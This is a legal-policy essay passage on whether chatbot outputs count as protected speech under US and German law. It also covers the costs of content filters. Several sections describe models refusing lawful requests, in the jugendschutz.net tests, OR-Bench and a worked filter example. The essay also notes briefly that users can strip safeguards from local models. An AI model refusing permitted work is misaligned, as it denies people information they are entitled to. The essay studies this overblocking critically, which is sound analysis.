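A model has no rights under the Basic Law or the American constitution, but it does not follow that the state may regulate its outputs as freely as it regulates car exhaust. Salib (2024) comes closest to that view, arguing in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with free speech rights communicates anything.

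Developers, in his account, do not speak through the model, because they build it to produce text on almost any subject, including subjects they know nothing about and opinions they would reject. Users do not speak through it either, because they ask for something they had not thought of themselves, and a person who asks a friend a question is not the author of the friend's answer. A company's speech rights derive from those of people, so if no person has spoken, the company has no speech right to claim. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy reach the same conclusion with a different argument, described in Lawfare. They argue that speech requires a speaker who knows what he is saying when he says it, and that nobody knows what a model will say.

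Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, mainly wants to allow laws against outputs that help people build weapons. He is much more cautious about laws against hateful outputs. In American law, people have a right to listen even to someone who has no right to speak. In Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited, which suggests that the government can override this right fairly easily. But that case involved immigration and national security. A ban on bigoted outputs would restrict what citizens may hear according to its political viewpoint, and Salib is unsure whether courts would uphold it. He advises legislators to prohibit all threats and extremely provocative insults, including racist ones. Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law also treats general laws more favourably than laws against particular opinions.

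Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, think the constitution should protect AI outputs. They rely partly on developers' rights but more on those of users, who want to read the answers and use them in their own writing. Another article in Lawfare compares AI companies to publishers who set the direction of a newspaper. That comparison is stronger for Grok, whose operator told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, than for a chatbot whose maker wants it to have no opinions. But a company that describes the answers as its own editorial work will find it harder to argue, as Google did in Munich, that it only passes on other people's information.

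Both camps accept that users have rights. They mostly disagree about how strong a reason the state needs to interfere with those rights.

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones* after her teenage son, who had talked with it, killed himself. In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights that qualification. The judge also let the company invoke its users' right to receive the output, which is strange but not contradictory. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, criticised the ruling in a brief as a break with the tradition of applying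 the First Amendment to new media.

*The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court will review the decision. It contrasts the decision with Walters v. OpenAI, also from May 2025, in which ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. The judge in that case applied ordinary defamation law, treating the output like a publisher's speech, and OpenAI won. The argument continues in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she disputes that the First Amendment shields the company.

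The most recent conflict is over a Minnesota ban on tools. Since 1 August 2026, companies there have been prohibited from letting users generate realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to 500,000 dollars. xAI sued, and a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. A federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it leaves open whether the images are speech. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Musk or for such apps, yet considers the law far too broad. American courts would almost certainly reject a ban on hateful text if they hesitate over fake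 nudes.

The question is different in Europe, because the state may also restrict a good deal of human speech. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, argues that protected speech can exist without a human speaker. Of the usual reasons for free speech, he finds distrust of government control the most relevant, since it applies whatever the source of a text. The Basic Law directly supports part of this argument. Article 5 gives everyone the right to inform themselves from generally accessible sources. In 1969 the Constitutional Court relied on this right, rather than any right of the Communist publisher, when it sided with a West German whose copy of an East German newspaper the authorities had confiscated.

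A chatbot open to everyone plausibly counts as such a source, although the wording fits less neatly with an answer generated only on request. The right has the same limits as freedom of opinion, so it would not stop Germany from requiring chatbots to avoid incitement or Holocaust denial. The right would matter if the requirement led companies to refuse lawful questions on a large scale, because people who had done nothing wrong would lose access to information.

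### What a filter gets wrong

A judge in an incitement case knows who published the text, where it appeared and how people reacted. The judge has months to decide and must give sound reasons for rejecting a harmless interpretation. A filter has to classify a request in about a second, based only on its wording and perhaps the earlier conversation. A teacher who wants a 1930s leaflet for a history lesson and an extremist who wants one to distribute may type the same words. Satire is even harder to classify, because it often works by giving hateful lines to a character the reader is meant to despise.

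The jugendschutz.net tests show that refusing a harmful request can also block legitimate uses. Grok at first refused to list Holocaust denial posts and later complied, and the testers preferred the refusal. But their own request was lawful research, and a historian studying denial would need the same list. ChatGPT declined to write cruel messages for the class chat and offered 30 self-deprecating jokes instead. That was surely the right response to a schoolboy, but it would be of little use to a teacher preparing a lesson on bullying.

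*OR-Bench* (2025), a larger test by Justin Cui and three colleagues, examined 32 models using a collection of 80,000 requests that sound harmful but are not. Models that were better at declining harmful requests generally also declined more harmless ones. The requests are sorted into ten types of harm, including hate, so the test has no separate figure for history or satire. A model wrote the requests, so they may not resemble what real teachers or comedians ask.

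Invented but plausible numbers show how the errors add up. Suppose that, of the service's ten million requests a day, 1,000 ask for criminal propaganda, 100,000 are lawful but touch on similar subjects, such as Nazi history or racist language, and the remaining 9,899,000 are unrelated. The looser filter stops 95 per cent of the propaganda requests, but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the sensitive lawful ones and 0.01 per cent of the unrelated ones. The stricter filter stops 99 per cent of the propaganda requests, but wrongly refuses 15 per cent of the sensitive lawful ones and 0.05 per cent of the unrelated ones.

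| Requests per day | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda requests stopped | 950 | 990 |
| Propaganda requests let through | 50 | 10 |
| Sensitive lawful requests refused | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Other lawful requests refused | 990 | 4,950 |
| All lawful requests refused | 5,990 | 19,950 |

Even the looser filter blocks about six lawful requests for every criminal one, because lawful requests are far more common. Each day, the stricter filter blocks 40 more propaganda texts and 13,960 more lawful requests than the looser one, or about 350 lawful requests for each additional text. If only one in ten of those texts would have been published, it blocks about 3,500 more lawful requests for each publication it prevents.

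These error rates are not especially pessimistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a filter aimed mainly at chemical weapons, a much clearer target than hatred. The filter raised the model's refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. At ten million such requests a day, that would mean 38,000 more refusals daily.

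One wrong refusal does little harm, since the user can rephrase the question or try another chatbot, and it is less serious than a wrongful conviction. But a refused user, unlike a convicted person, usually can't appeal. A popular model also makes the same mistake for everyone who asks, whereas a thousand human editors would make different ones.

How much overblocking a law causes depends largely on what it penalises. If a company is penalised for every hateful output that slips through but not for refusing lawful requests, it will choose the stricter filter. A sensible regulator would therefore measure both kinds of error, using test questions from historians and satirists as well as from extremists. It could also demand more care with public posts than with private chats. In case C, the company can strictly filter whatever its account is about to post, and a reader who gets no public reply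 about Auschwitz can still ask the chatbot privately. In case A, the same strictness would do more harm to lawful users and protect almost nobody.

### When no provider stands in between

All of this assumes that somebody operates the filter, but Goger's talk in Erlangen dealt with cases where nobody does. He said that the state can tell the operator of a hosted model how to train it and what safeguards to add. When people run a model on their own computers, however, he said the authorities can hardly intervene, and nothing in the technology encourages users to follow the rules. Researchers have shown that people can remove a model's safeguards with limited effort and equipment. Goger compared the contest to a game of cat and mouse and concluded that safeguards are not the final answer, because the phase of purely hosted models is over.

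His second complaint, which prosecutors raise less often, was that safeguards can narrow public debate, because a model's makers decide which subjects it avoids. A user can quickly arrive at opinions that are lawful but that the company finds awkward. Goger also mentioned Google's attempt to correct stereotypes in generated pictures, which produced diverse but unrealistic groups of people.

Together, these points support the objection that safety duties would burden lawful users while failing to stop the propagandists they target. Strict safeguards hinder a student with a lawful question, but a committed propagandist can download a model and remove its safeguards.

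The objection is strong but probably not decisive. Grok's Holocaust denial and the antisemitic videos on Sora 2 came from hosted services, whose operators can be regulated. Many people who misuse chatbots are not committed propagandists. A pupil who wants to torment a classmate will use whatever is on his phone, and may well give up if that doesn't work. AI lets a propagandist produce more texts, but he still has to publish them somewhere, and Section 130 and the platform's duties then apply as they would to anyone else's. The objection therefore counts more against strict filters in private chats than against checks on what platforms publish.

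Parliament could go further and restrict open-weight models in general. That would burden universities and small companies that use them for ordinary purposes, and it would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Requiring the original developer to test a model before release is more reasonable, as long as the law does not hold the developer responsible for what others later turn it into.

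Case D calls for a narrower measure than any of the five options. Parliament could make it an offence to release a model whose purpose is to produce incitement, along the lines of the existing offence for hacking tools. Prosecutors would not need to find a user who had posted anything, or to argue that the billions of numbers in a model are a hateful text. In 2009 the Constitutional Court read the hacking offence narrowly, so that it does not cover ordinary security software merely because criminals can also use it. General-purpose models would need the same protection, as would researchers who train hateful models to improve detection. The offence would catch a programmer in Germany who advertises his model as a propaganda machine, but one who keeps quiet about its purpose or lives abroad would face much less risk of prosecution.
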